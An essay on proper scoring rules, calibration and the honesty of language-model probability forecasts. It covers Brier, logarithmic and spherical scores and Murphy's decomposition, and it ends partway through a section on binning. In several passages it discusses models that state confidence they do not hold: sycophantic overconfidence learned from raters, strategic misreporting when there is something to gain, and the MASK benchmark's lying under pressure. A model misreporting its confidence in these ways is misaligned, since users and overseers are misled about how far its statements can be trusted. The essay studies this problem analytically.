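# Proper Scoring Rules, Calibration and the Honesty of Language Model Forecasts

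## Belief, report and outcome

A probability forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Meteorologists and statisticians have graded such forecasts for decades by comparing the stated probabilities with what later happened, and researchers now do the same with language models. These grades measure how well the probabilities fit events, but they don't directly measure whether the forecaster believes them. A forecaster can give a bad probability because its belief is wrong or because it states something other than its belief.

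Suppose a model forecasts whether building projects will finish on time, and it believes that projects of a certain kind have a 0.9 probability of doing so. Such projects actually finish on time 70% of the time, and no available evidence separates the ones that will from the ones that won't, so 0.7 is the best probability anyone could give. The model can state its belief of 0.9 and be overconfident, or state 0.7, which it does not believe, and match the facts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap in a real forecasting model, whose answers were correct 70% of the time when it gave them a probability of 0.93.

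The model's *credence* is the probability it actually holds, here 0.9, whether or not it ever states it. Its *report* is the probability it states. The *outcome* is 1 if the project finished on time and 0 if it did not. *Honesty* is agreement between report and credence, so the model that reports 0.9 is honest and the one that reports 0.7 is not. *Calibration* is agreement between reports and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Of the two models, only the dishonest one is calibrated. *Accuracy* is closeness of reports to outcomes, as measured by a score.

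The Brier score measures accuracy as the mean squared difference between reports and outcomes, so lower is better. When the events happen 70% of the time, reports of 0.9 score 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25 on average, and reports of 0.7 score 0.21. The honest model, which reports its credence of 0.9, does no better here than a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question and also scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's credence gives the best *expected* score, but that expectation is calculated from the forecaster's own credences, and this forecaster's credences are too high.

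*Belief error* is the credence minus the best probability the evidence supports, here 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. *Misreport* is the report minus the credence, whether or not the difference is deliberate. The model's misreport is zero if it reports 0.9 and −0.2 if it reports 0.7, which cancels the belief error.

Honesty, accuracy and calibration are separate properties, and no two of them guarantee the third. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, and if it believes 0.7 each time it is also honest, but its accuracy is mediocre and its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A forecaster who sincerely gives 0.9 to a hundred events that all occur and 0.1 to a hundred that all fail to occur is honest and very accurate, with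 a Brier score of 0.01, but is miscalibrated because the events given 90% happened every time. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share. Such a model would not be honest, though its reports would also be accurate if that person is well informed.

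### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and computes a probability for each possible next token. To write text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on a vast amount of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to the actual next token.

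Most developers then train the model by reward. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a rater grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make highly graded answers more likely. The rater may be a person, another model, or a formula that checks the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Raters grade only the text, because they cannot observe the model's credence.

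The simplest of the three common ways to obtain a probability from such a system is to ask for one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical procedure. After the model has answered a question, a follow-up message reads "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and a script extracts the number from the reply. Sometimes the reply contains no number, and the researchers have to drop the case.

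A researcher with access to the token probabilities can skip the written number. The same study shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and computes

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

from the probabilities of the two tokens at the start of the reply. If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, with the remainder spread over other tokens, the result is 0.75. For free-form answers one can instead take the probability of the answer's own words, but this runs into a difficulty that Lin and colleagues describe. A claim has many paraphrases, and each may get a low probability even when the model is in no doubt about the claim. Developers of leading commercial models also often withhold token probabilities altogether.

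The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 trials out of 100, which might suggest a confidence of about 95%. They object that the count depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature T. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled, so a 70–30 split between two one-token answers at temperature 1 becomes roughly 84–16 at temperature 0.5, though the network has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the settings that leave the trained distribution as it is, but even then they find no good account of why answer frequencies should track strength of belief. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in "yes" who always names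 the more likely outcome will answer "yes" every time, which would wrongly suggest a confidence of 100%.

These methods often disagree. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them on 23 variants of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated samples, then hedging phrases such as "probably". Stated percentages were the worst calibrated and tended to be multiples of five. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-based confidence on the same questions.

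The evidence does not establish that token probabilities are the real credence and the stated number a corruption of it. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options in a smaller test, hedging phrases did better than token probabilities, though both did badly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the three methods on 50 hard science questions and found differences too small, for so few cases, to rank them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measure can change which method looks better, even when the answers are identical. Even a stable ranking would not settle which number is the model's credence, because it would show only which number best fits the facts, and a credence can fit them poorly.

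### What credence means for a model

Researchers have established ways to measure a person's credences without simply trusting what the person says. One is to offer a choice between a dollar if P happens and a dollar if Q happens, which shows which event the person thinks is more likely. Another is to pay the person according to a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither method works on a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it if it could.

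A model's statement that it is 90% sure is weak evidence of an inner state, because training on human text would lead it to produce such sentences whether or not it had anything like a credence. Token probabilities seem more promising because they come from inside the network, but *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that they concern the next token, while a credence concerns a whole proposition.

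It is often better to ascribe a credence to a model at a given point in a given conversation than to the trained network itself. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. Differences between the stretches of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities.

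Philosophers have not settled whether models have credences. Keeling and Street judged in 2024 that it was plausible but that the evidence was inconclusive. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets one discuss how a model behaves without deciding whether its beliefs are real. Quasi-beliefs are probably enough for studying honesty, but researchers need a number for the credence that they obtain independently of the report, because if the report defined the credence, every report would be honest by definition.

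As a working definition, then, a model's credence is the probability that best explains its *other* behaviour, or the probability encoded in its activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. These correspond to the dispositions to act and the internal representations that Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* when they ask whether a model has beliefs.

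Smolin and Wilder infer one number per case from some of a model's answers and decisions, then check whether it predicts the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions are good. Researchers also study a model's internals by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a quantity from the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein add the condition that the model must use the information the probe finds when working out what to write.

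A model's actions can fail to reflect an estimate present in its activations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated two-player games against opponents with fixed strategies, and used probes to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the activations. Acting on that estimate would have done better than the model's own play in about 95% of games. However, the researchers trained the probes on the opponents' true strategies. A probe trained this way finds the most accurate estimate it can extract, whether or not the model relies on it, and Sobotka and colleagues note that this estimate need not be a belief in the philosophical sense.

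This makes honesty ambiguous. Suppose the activations encode 0.7, but the model bets as if the probability were 0.9 and reports 0.9. The report is honest judged by the model's behaviour but 0.2 too high judged by its activations. Anyone who accuses a model of misreporting should therefore specify which credence they mean, and the accusation is much better supported when the two credences agree.

### Deception and failures of expression

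A clear gap between a model's report and its credence does not by itself show deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that the receiver take it as true. Its test compares what a model states under pressure with how it answers neutral questions. The paper uses "accuracy" for the match between belief and truth, whereas in forecasting the word applies to reports. A model's report can differ from its credence without any intent to deceive, because the model can fail to express what it encodes.

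In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) think this is what usually happens when models overstate their confidence. They studied three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters. In one family, a single direction in the space of activations tracked how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction that tracked the model's stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it. Directions for unrelated quantities are expected to be almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result fits a missing connection better than it fits concealment. This interpretation is less clear when the model solves a problem and rates its confidence in the same reply, because the directions for confidence and correctness then point against each other. Miao and Ungar attribute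 this to interference from the reasoning, and they describe the overconfidence as a readout failure.

Hedging phrases are also an unreliable guide to a model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated the confidence behind phrases like "I think" from the agreement among repeated samples, for 13 models on 11 datasets. They tested whether each model used the phrases consistently, not whether it used them as people do. Within one dataset, the confidence behind a phrase was fairly stable, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16. Across datasets, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. This inconsistency does not look like deception, because a model would gain nothing obvious from it.

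Lin and colleagues define an honest model as one that can communicate what it represents internally and will not misrepresent it. A model can therefore fail to be honest either because it cannot express what it represents or because it deceives.

Some misreports are harder to classify. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning leads a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. For example, if raters prefer confident answers, a model with a credence of 0.7 might learn to write "90%" out of habit. This overstates its credence by 0.2, but the model is not deceiving anyone unless it aims to mislead the reader. The practical problem is also milder, because a developer can correct a fixed habit with a table that converts each stated probability into the frequency with which such forecasts came true in the past.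 The table is of little use against a model that misreports only when it has something to gain.

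## Proper scoring rules and why honesty scores best

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score. Brier, who worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, worried that grading changed the forecasts. A forecaster who knows the formula may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather, and may then forecast something he does not expect. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system".

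In meteorology, hedging includes exaggeration as well as the caution the word usually implies. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* cites a 1978 definition by Allan Murphy under which a forecaster hedges whenever his forecast differs from his judgement. The issue became more important in practice in 1965, when the Weather Bureau made probability-of-rain forecasts an official product nationwide, as Wilks recounts in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. In 1967, Murphy and Edward Epstein considered two plausible statements. One was that a meteorologist's probabilities should express his true beliefs, and the other was that a meteorologist who works under a scoring system can, and should, hedge to get the best score. Jolliffe points out that the two are compatible if hedging cannot improve the score.

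Brier's formula adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every possible outcome, then averages the totals across forecasts. With two outcomes, rain and no rain, this counts each error twice, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern version. Brier illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, made for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, and a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself".

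*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of the general property, in 1956. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual credence, and *strictly* proper if every other report has a worse one.

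### Three proper scores

Let p be the forecaster's credence and r its report. The Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the event occurs and r² if it does not. The forecaster gives these two cases probabilities p and 1 − p, so it expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster's report does not affect p(1 − p), which comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the event. The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

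The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is −ln r if the event occurs and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. To see the cost of a misreport, subtract the expected penalty of the honest report from that of the report r:

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x. Applying that inequality to r/p and to (1 − r)/(1 − p) shows that the negative of the divergence is at most (r − p) + (p − r) = 0, with equality only when r = p, so the logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It penalizes extreme reports much more than the Brier score does. For a forecaster with a credence of 0.7,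 reporting 0.99 instead of 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.084 and the expected logarithmic score by 0.78, and reporting 1 makes the expected logarithmic penalty infinite.

The spherical score is less common. It is a reward, so higher is better, and it equals r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) if the event occurs and (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²) if it does not. A geometric argument shows that honesty maximizes the expected reward. If we draw the credence as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow from the origin to (r, 1 − r), the expected reward is the length of the credence arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. The forecaster cannot change that length, and the cosine is largest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only when r = p.

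### Two scores that do not do the job

Squaring the error can look like an arbitrary choice. The obvious alternative is to use the plain distance between report and outcome, |r − x|, where x is 1 or 0. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, call this rule "apparently reasonable" and show how it fails. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of

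0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r

which falls steadily as r rises. The honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1 has one of 0.30, so the forecaster should claim certainty. The same happens for every credence above 0.5, and every credence below 0.5 leads to a report of 0. A reader of these forecasts could not tell a forecaster who is 51% sure from one who is 99% sure.

Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the favoured answer is right, has the milder fault of neither rewarding nor penalising exaggeration. Reports of 0.55 and 0.95 both favour "yes", so they count as right on the same questions. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects to be right 70% of the time whichever of the two it gives. No report has a higher expected score than the honest one, so the rule is proper, but Gneiting and Raftery class it as not strictly proper because many other reports do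 equally well.

The table gives the expected result of four reports for a forecaster whose credence is 0.7.

| Rule | Report 0.55 | Report 0.70 | Report 0.95 | Report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.210 | 0.273 | 0.300 |
| Logarithmic (lower is better) | 0.658 | 0.611 | 0.935 | infinite |
| Spherical (higher is better) | 0.732 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 0.700 |
| Absolute error (lower is better) | 0.480 | 0.420 | 0.320 | 0.300 |
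| Plain accuracy (higher is better) | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

### Proper scores as convex curves

A single theorem describes nearly all of the infinitely many proper scoring rules. McCarthy gave a version in 1956, Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it rigorously and extended it to forecasts of any kind of quantity. For events that either happen or don't, the theorem concerns convex curves, which, like the cross-section of a bowl, never bend downwards.

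This is easiest to see if we treat the negative of the Brier penalty as a reward and plot expected reward against credence, from 0 to 1. For a fixed report, say 0.7, the reward is −0.09 if the event occurs and −0.49 if it does not. The expected reward is the average of these two values weighted by the credence, so its graph is a straight line from −0.49 at credence 0 to −0.09 at credence 1. Each possible report has its own line.

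A forecaster who always reports its credence p is on a different line for each credence, and its expected reward traces the curve G(p) = −p(1 − p). If the rule is proper, the line for a report of 0.7 must touch this curve at a credence of 0.7, where that report is honest. The line must not rise above the curve anywhere else, or a forecaster with some other credence would gain by reporting 0.7. The line is therefore tangent to the curve. The same reasoning applies to every report, so the curve never falls below any of its tangents, which means it is convex.

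The argument also runs backwards, which gives a recipe for making proper rules. Take any convex curve G and draw the tangent at r. Its height at the right-hand edge, where the credence is 1, is the reward for r if the event occurs, and its height at the left-hand edge is the reward if it does not:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the tangent at r. At 0.7, the Brier curve has height −0.21 and slope 0.4, so the score is −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 if the event happens and −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49 if it doesn't, which matches the Brier rule. When scores are written as penalties, the curves are concave instead of convex, and Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem in that form.

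The vertical gap between the curve and the tangent is the amount a forecaster expects to lose by misreporting. At a credence of 0.9, the Brier curve is at −0.09 and the tangent from 0.7 is at −0.13, so a forecaster who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 expects to lose 0.04, the square of 0.2. For the logarithmic score, the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For plain accuracy, the curve is a V with two straight pieces that meet at 0.5. Reports of 0.55 and 0.95 lie on the same piece and share a tangent, so the rule scores them identically. A rule is strictly proper when its curve has no straight pieces.

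Absolute error is a useful check on the theorem, because an honest forecaster's expected reward under it, −2p(1 − p), is also a convex curve. But the line for a report of 0.7 has a slope of 0.4, while the tangent to the curve at that point has a slope of 0.8. The line therefore crosses the curve, and forecasters with credences between 0.5 and 0.7 would gain by reporting 0.7.

The choice among proper rules still matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and one forecaster always reports 0.99 while another always reports 0.75. Both rules discussed here, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, would rank a forecaster who always reports 0.9 above either of them. Relative to that forecaster, the Brier score gives the first an average excess penalty of 0.008 and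 the second 0.023, so it favours the first. The logarithmic score favours the second, with an excess penalty of 0.07 against 0.14, because it heavily penalises reports near certainty that turn out wrong.

### How much a misreport costs

Honest reports get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, but often by a very small margin. Under the Brier score, reporting a probability 0.05 away from one's credence raises the expected penalty by 0.05² = 0.0025, whatever the credence. Suppose a client pays a forecaster $100 per question, minus $100 times the Brier penalty. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects $79 if it reports 0.7 and $78.75 if it reports 0.75. Anyone who wants the higher forecast could therefore make it the more profitable report by offering the forecaster more than 25 cents.

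Thinking of the forecast as advice to a buyer helps explain why the penalty for a small misreport is so low. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 1989 result by Mark Schervish that a proper score amounts to a weighted collection of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs, with a price drawn uniformly at random between $0 and $1, and a buyer who takes it whenever the report is above the price. If the credence is 0.70 and the report is 0.75, the buyer makes a mistake, judged by the forecaster's credence, only when the price falls between 70 and 75 cents. That happens 5% of the time and loses 2.5 cents on average, so the expected loss is $0.00125. The Brier penalty is 0.0025, exactly double that number. Halving the misreport halves both the frequency of mistakes and their average size, so the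 expected loss falls to a quarter.

Because the expected penalty for a misreport starts out flat, almost any steady outside incentive will move the best report at least slightly away from the credence. If the forecaster gains b for each unit by which it raises its report, overstating by d gains it bd and loses it d² in expected score, so the best choice is d = b/2 (as long as the report stays between 0 and 1). With b = 0.1, the forecaster overstates by 0.05. Multiplying the score by ten keeps it proper but only reduces the overstatement to 0.005.

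The logarithmic score gives a stronger incentive for honesty near 0 and 1. Reporting 0.75 when you believe 0.70 worsens your expected logarithmic score by about 0.006, while reporting 0.06 when you believe 0.01 worsens it by about 0.033. The two misreports worsen the expected Brier score equally. A developer who cares about rare events might therefore prefer the logarithmic score, although it occasionally gives enormous penalties.

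Small expected penalties are also hard to see in the results. If an event has a probability of 0.7, a report of 0.75 gets a better Brier score than the honest 0.7 whenever the event occurs, which is on seven questions out of ten. The honest report still scores better on average because it does much better on the other three. It takes roughly 1,300 independent questions of this kind before the average advantage of honesty is twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much an average varies by chance. A forecaster that learns only from its scores would therefore need a lot of feedback to discover that the exaggeration was a mistake.

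### What the theorem assumes

The proofs assume that the forecaster chooses its report only to get the best expected score, not to finish first in a contest or please a reader. They also assume that the report doesn't affect the event, whereas a published forecast of a bank run might affect whether one happens. Finally, the evaluator must score every question, because a forecaster whose report influences which questions count has another reason to distort it.

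The forecaster must also be free to state its credence exactly. Many weather services publish ranges, such as a 10–20% chance of rain. Mitchell and Ferro proved that applying the Brier score to the middle of the range is proper only when all the ranges have the same width. If the only options were 0–10% and 10–100%, for example, the midpoints would be 0.05 and 0.55, and a forecaster with a credence of 0.2 would do better to choose 0–10%, which does not contain it. This is mostly not a problem for language models, whose stated percentages tend to be multiples of five. Rounding to evenly spaced values creates no comparable reason to pick the wrong one, with a minor exception at 0 and 100, where the rounding intervals are only half as wide.

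Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem is about the forecaster's own credence. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that if Babur believes an event has probability p, a proper rule gives him the best expected score, calculated from his own credence, when he announces p. The second is that if Alice and Babur are both honest, but only Alice's credence equals the true probability, Alice will have the better score in the long run. The same inequality proves both claims, using Babur's credence as the probability in the first and the true frequency in the second.

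When a model is overconfident, its honest report can score worse than a dishonest one. In the building-projects example, the model's credence is 0.9. Based on that credence, its expected Brier penalty is 0.09 if it reports 0.9 and 0.13 if it reports 0.7. It therefore has a reason to be honest, although reporting 0.7 would score better.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports, but using one does not guarantee that any particular report was honest. To infer a forecaster's credence from its report, the evaluator has to assume that the forecaster responds to the incentive. This assumption is reasonable for a professional whose pay depends on the score. It is much less obvious for a language model answering a question in an ordinary conversation, where no score is at stake, and even a model trained on a proper score may not be trying to improve it. Grading a model's old forecasts with the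 Brier score measures their accuracy, but grading them later could not have motivated the model to report honestly when it made them.

### Seidenfeld's objection to calibration

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is a poor standard for judging forecasters, in both the long run and the short run. His argument counts against ignoring incentives and just checking a forecaster's calibration.

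The long-run objection is related to a theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A forecaster is coherent if its credences obey the laws of probability and it updates them on new evidence in the standard way. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster that learns the outcomes as it goes along is practically certain that its reports will match the frequencies in the long run. Two coherent forecasters can disagree about tomorrow's rain while each is practically certain that it will be well calibrated. Seidenfeld concluded that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

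He argued that, in the short run, a calibration score is improper and encourages hedging. A forecaster may predict the monthly frequency of rain much better than rain on any one day. Such a forecaster can look well calibrated by reporting the monthly frequency every day and ignoring what it knows about that day's weather. In Brier's ten cases, a constant report of 0.3 would have been perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would have been more than twice as bad as that of the real forecasts.

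The long-run objection seems to prove less than Seidenfeld wanted. A forecaster's certainty that it will be calibrated is a belief, and an evaluator with enough outcomes can find that it is false, so calibration can count against a forecaster that could never have expected it to. Dawid thought the theorem was destructive for the theory of coherence, because a coherent forecaster cannot allow for the possibility that its own forecasts will turn out to be miscalibrated, which often happens to real forecasters.

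The short-run objection is correct, and the usual reply accepts it. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are (for a single event, how close they are to 0 or 1). Always reporting 0.3 falls short of this goal because other calibrated forecasts could be sharper. Brier made a similar point in 1950, when he warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies was not enough to show that the forecasts were useful. His score depends both on that match and on how often the forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Because the score is proper, a forecaster who wants to score well has no reason to ignore what it knows about the day.

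## Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Brier warned in 1950 that forecasts can match the observed frequencies and still be of little use. In 1973, Allan Murphy made this point precise with an identity that splits the Brier score into three parts. *Reliability* measures how far the reports are from the observed frequencies. *Resolution* measures how far the observed frequencies for different reports are from the base rate, the overall share of events that occurred. *Uncertainty* depends only on the base rate, so forecasters cannot control it.

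Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To derive this, group the forecasts that share a report. Take one group in which every report is r, and suppose the event occurred in a fraction f of the cases. The squared error is (1 − r)² in those cases and r² in the others, so the group's average is

f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = f(1 − f) + (r − f)²

This is the algebra that showed the Brier score is strictly proper, with the observed frequency f in place of the credence. Reliability is the average of (r − f)² over all the forecasts.

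The other term, f(1 − f), is the same as f − f². Let m be the base rate. Over all the forecasts, the average of f is m, and the average of f² is m² plus the average of (f − m)². The average of f(1 − f) is therefore

m(1 − m) − average of (f − m)²

Here m(1 − m) is the uncertainty, and the average of (f − m)² is the resolution. None of the three parts can be negative, and resolution is the only one that lowers the score. The word "reliability" is confusing because a lower value is better. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better label.

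### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts, assigning a probability of 0.1 on 40 occasions, 0.5 on 30 and 0.9 on 30. The event occurs 8, 15 and 21 times respectively, so the base rate is 44/100 = 0.44.

| Report | Forecasts | Events | Frequency | Part of reliability | Part of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004 | 0.4 × 0.24² = 0.02304 |
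| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.06² = 0.00108 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012 | 0.3 × 0.26² = 0.02028 |
| All | 100 | 44 | 0.44 | 0.016 | 0.0444 |

The uncertainty is 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464, so the Brier score should be 0.016 − 0.0444 + 0.2464 = 0.218.

We can check this directly from the squared errors. The reports of 0.1 have 8 errors of 0.81 and 32 of 0.01, which add up to 6.8. The 30 reports of 0.5 have errors of 0.25 each, which add up to 7.5. The reports of 0.9 have 21 errors of 0.01 and 9 of 0.81, which also add up to 7.5. The total is 21.8, and dividing by the 100 reports gives a mean of 0.218.

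A forecaster who says 0.44 every time has only one group, and its frequency is 0.44. Reliability and resolution are both zero, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.2464. The forecaster in the table has a better score, lower by 0.0284. Resolution lowers that forecaster's score by 0.0444, but reports that are too extreme raise it by 0.016.

### The reliability diagram

Forecasters usually check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency against the reported probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points are at (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.7). The left point is above the diagonal and the right point is below it, so the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal, as is usual with overconfidence.

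Reliability is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate, 0.44. Both averages weight each point by its number of forecasts. A group of forecasts improves on the base rate if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line. All three groups do, but the reports of 0.9 only narrowly, since their point is 0.2 from the diagonal and 0.26 from the horizontal line.

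A reliability diagram cannot show why a point is off the diagonal. A forecaster that stated 0.9 may have believed it, or it may have believed 0.7 and exaggerated.

### What recalibration can fix

Someone who has seen the table could recalibrate this forecaster by reading its 0.1 as 0.2 and its 0.9 as 0.7. The recalibrated forecasts have a Brier score of 0.202. Reliability is the improvement from recalibrating, 0.218 − 0.202 = 0.016. Resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the base rate, 0.2464 − 0.202 = 0.0444. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that using recalibration in this way gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's.

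Resolution therefore measures the information in the reports, however badly the forecaster expresses it. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who says 0 whenever the event will happen and 1 whenever it won't. The forecaster's Brier score and reliability are both 1, the worst possible value, but its resolution equals the uncertainty, which is the maximum. Anyone who noticed the pattern could get perfect forecasts by reversing every report.

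Recalibration cannot add information that a forecaster's reports lack. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes two equally common kinds of case, one where the event has a probability of 0.9 and one where it has a probability of 0.1. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart and reports the true probabilities scores 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is resolution that the first forecaster could have had, and recalibrating its reports cannot recover it because they are the same in every case.

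Murphy's uncertainty is better understood as the score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate than as the unpredictable part of the events. In the same example, it is 0.25, but a forecaster who also knows which kind each case is would score 0.09.

The building-projects model gave every project a 0.9 probability of finishing on time, but only 70% did. Its Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.04 for reliability, 0 for resolution and 0.21 for uncertainty. Recalibration can lower the score to 0.21, which matches the base rate's score, but no further, because the model gives every project the same probability.

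### Other proper scores

Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits in the same way as squared error, for any finite number of possible outcomes. He credits DeGroot and Fienberg with a similar 1982 result for yes-or-no events.

Each strictly proper score comes with two functions. The *entropy* e(p) is the penalty that a forecaster with credence p expects when it reports p. The *divergence* d(r, p) is the additional penalty it expects if it reports r instead. Bröcker's identity is

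average score = average of d(r, f) − average of d(m, f) + e(m)

and the three terms are again reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (r − p)², which gives back Murphy's version.

The logarithmic score of the 100 forecasts is 0.655, which is reliability (0.064) minus resolution (0.095) plus uncertainty (0.686). The forecaster still does better than the base rate, but overconfidence cancels about two-thirds of the gain from resolution, compared with about a third under the Brier score. The difference is expected because the logarithmic score penalizes extreme reports more heavily.

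Siegert's subtraction can be applied to any score, but the parts may not make sense if the score is improper. If we grade the 100 forecasts by absolute error, for example, the penalty is 0.356, and recalibration raises it to 0.404. The "reliability" is then −0.048, because absolute error rewards exaggerated forecasts.

Bröcker also links resolution to a way of comparing forecasters that doesn't depend on the choice of score. Suppose Ann could imitate Bob's forecasts by adding random noise to her own or by merging some of them. Her forecasts are then *sufficient* for his, and Bröcker shows that her resolution is at least as high as Bob's under every strictly proper score. For example, if Bob merges the reports of 0.5 and 0.9 in the table, his resolution under the Brier score falls from 0.0444 to 0.0384. When neither forecaster could imitate the other, which one has more resolution may depend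 on the score.

### Bins

Murphy's identity is exact only if every forecast in a group has the same report. When reports can take any value, researchers usually divide the scale into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and use the average report in each bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the three parts then no longer add up to the Brier score. Two more terms are necessary:

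Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − C

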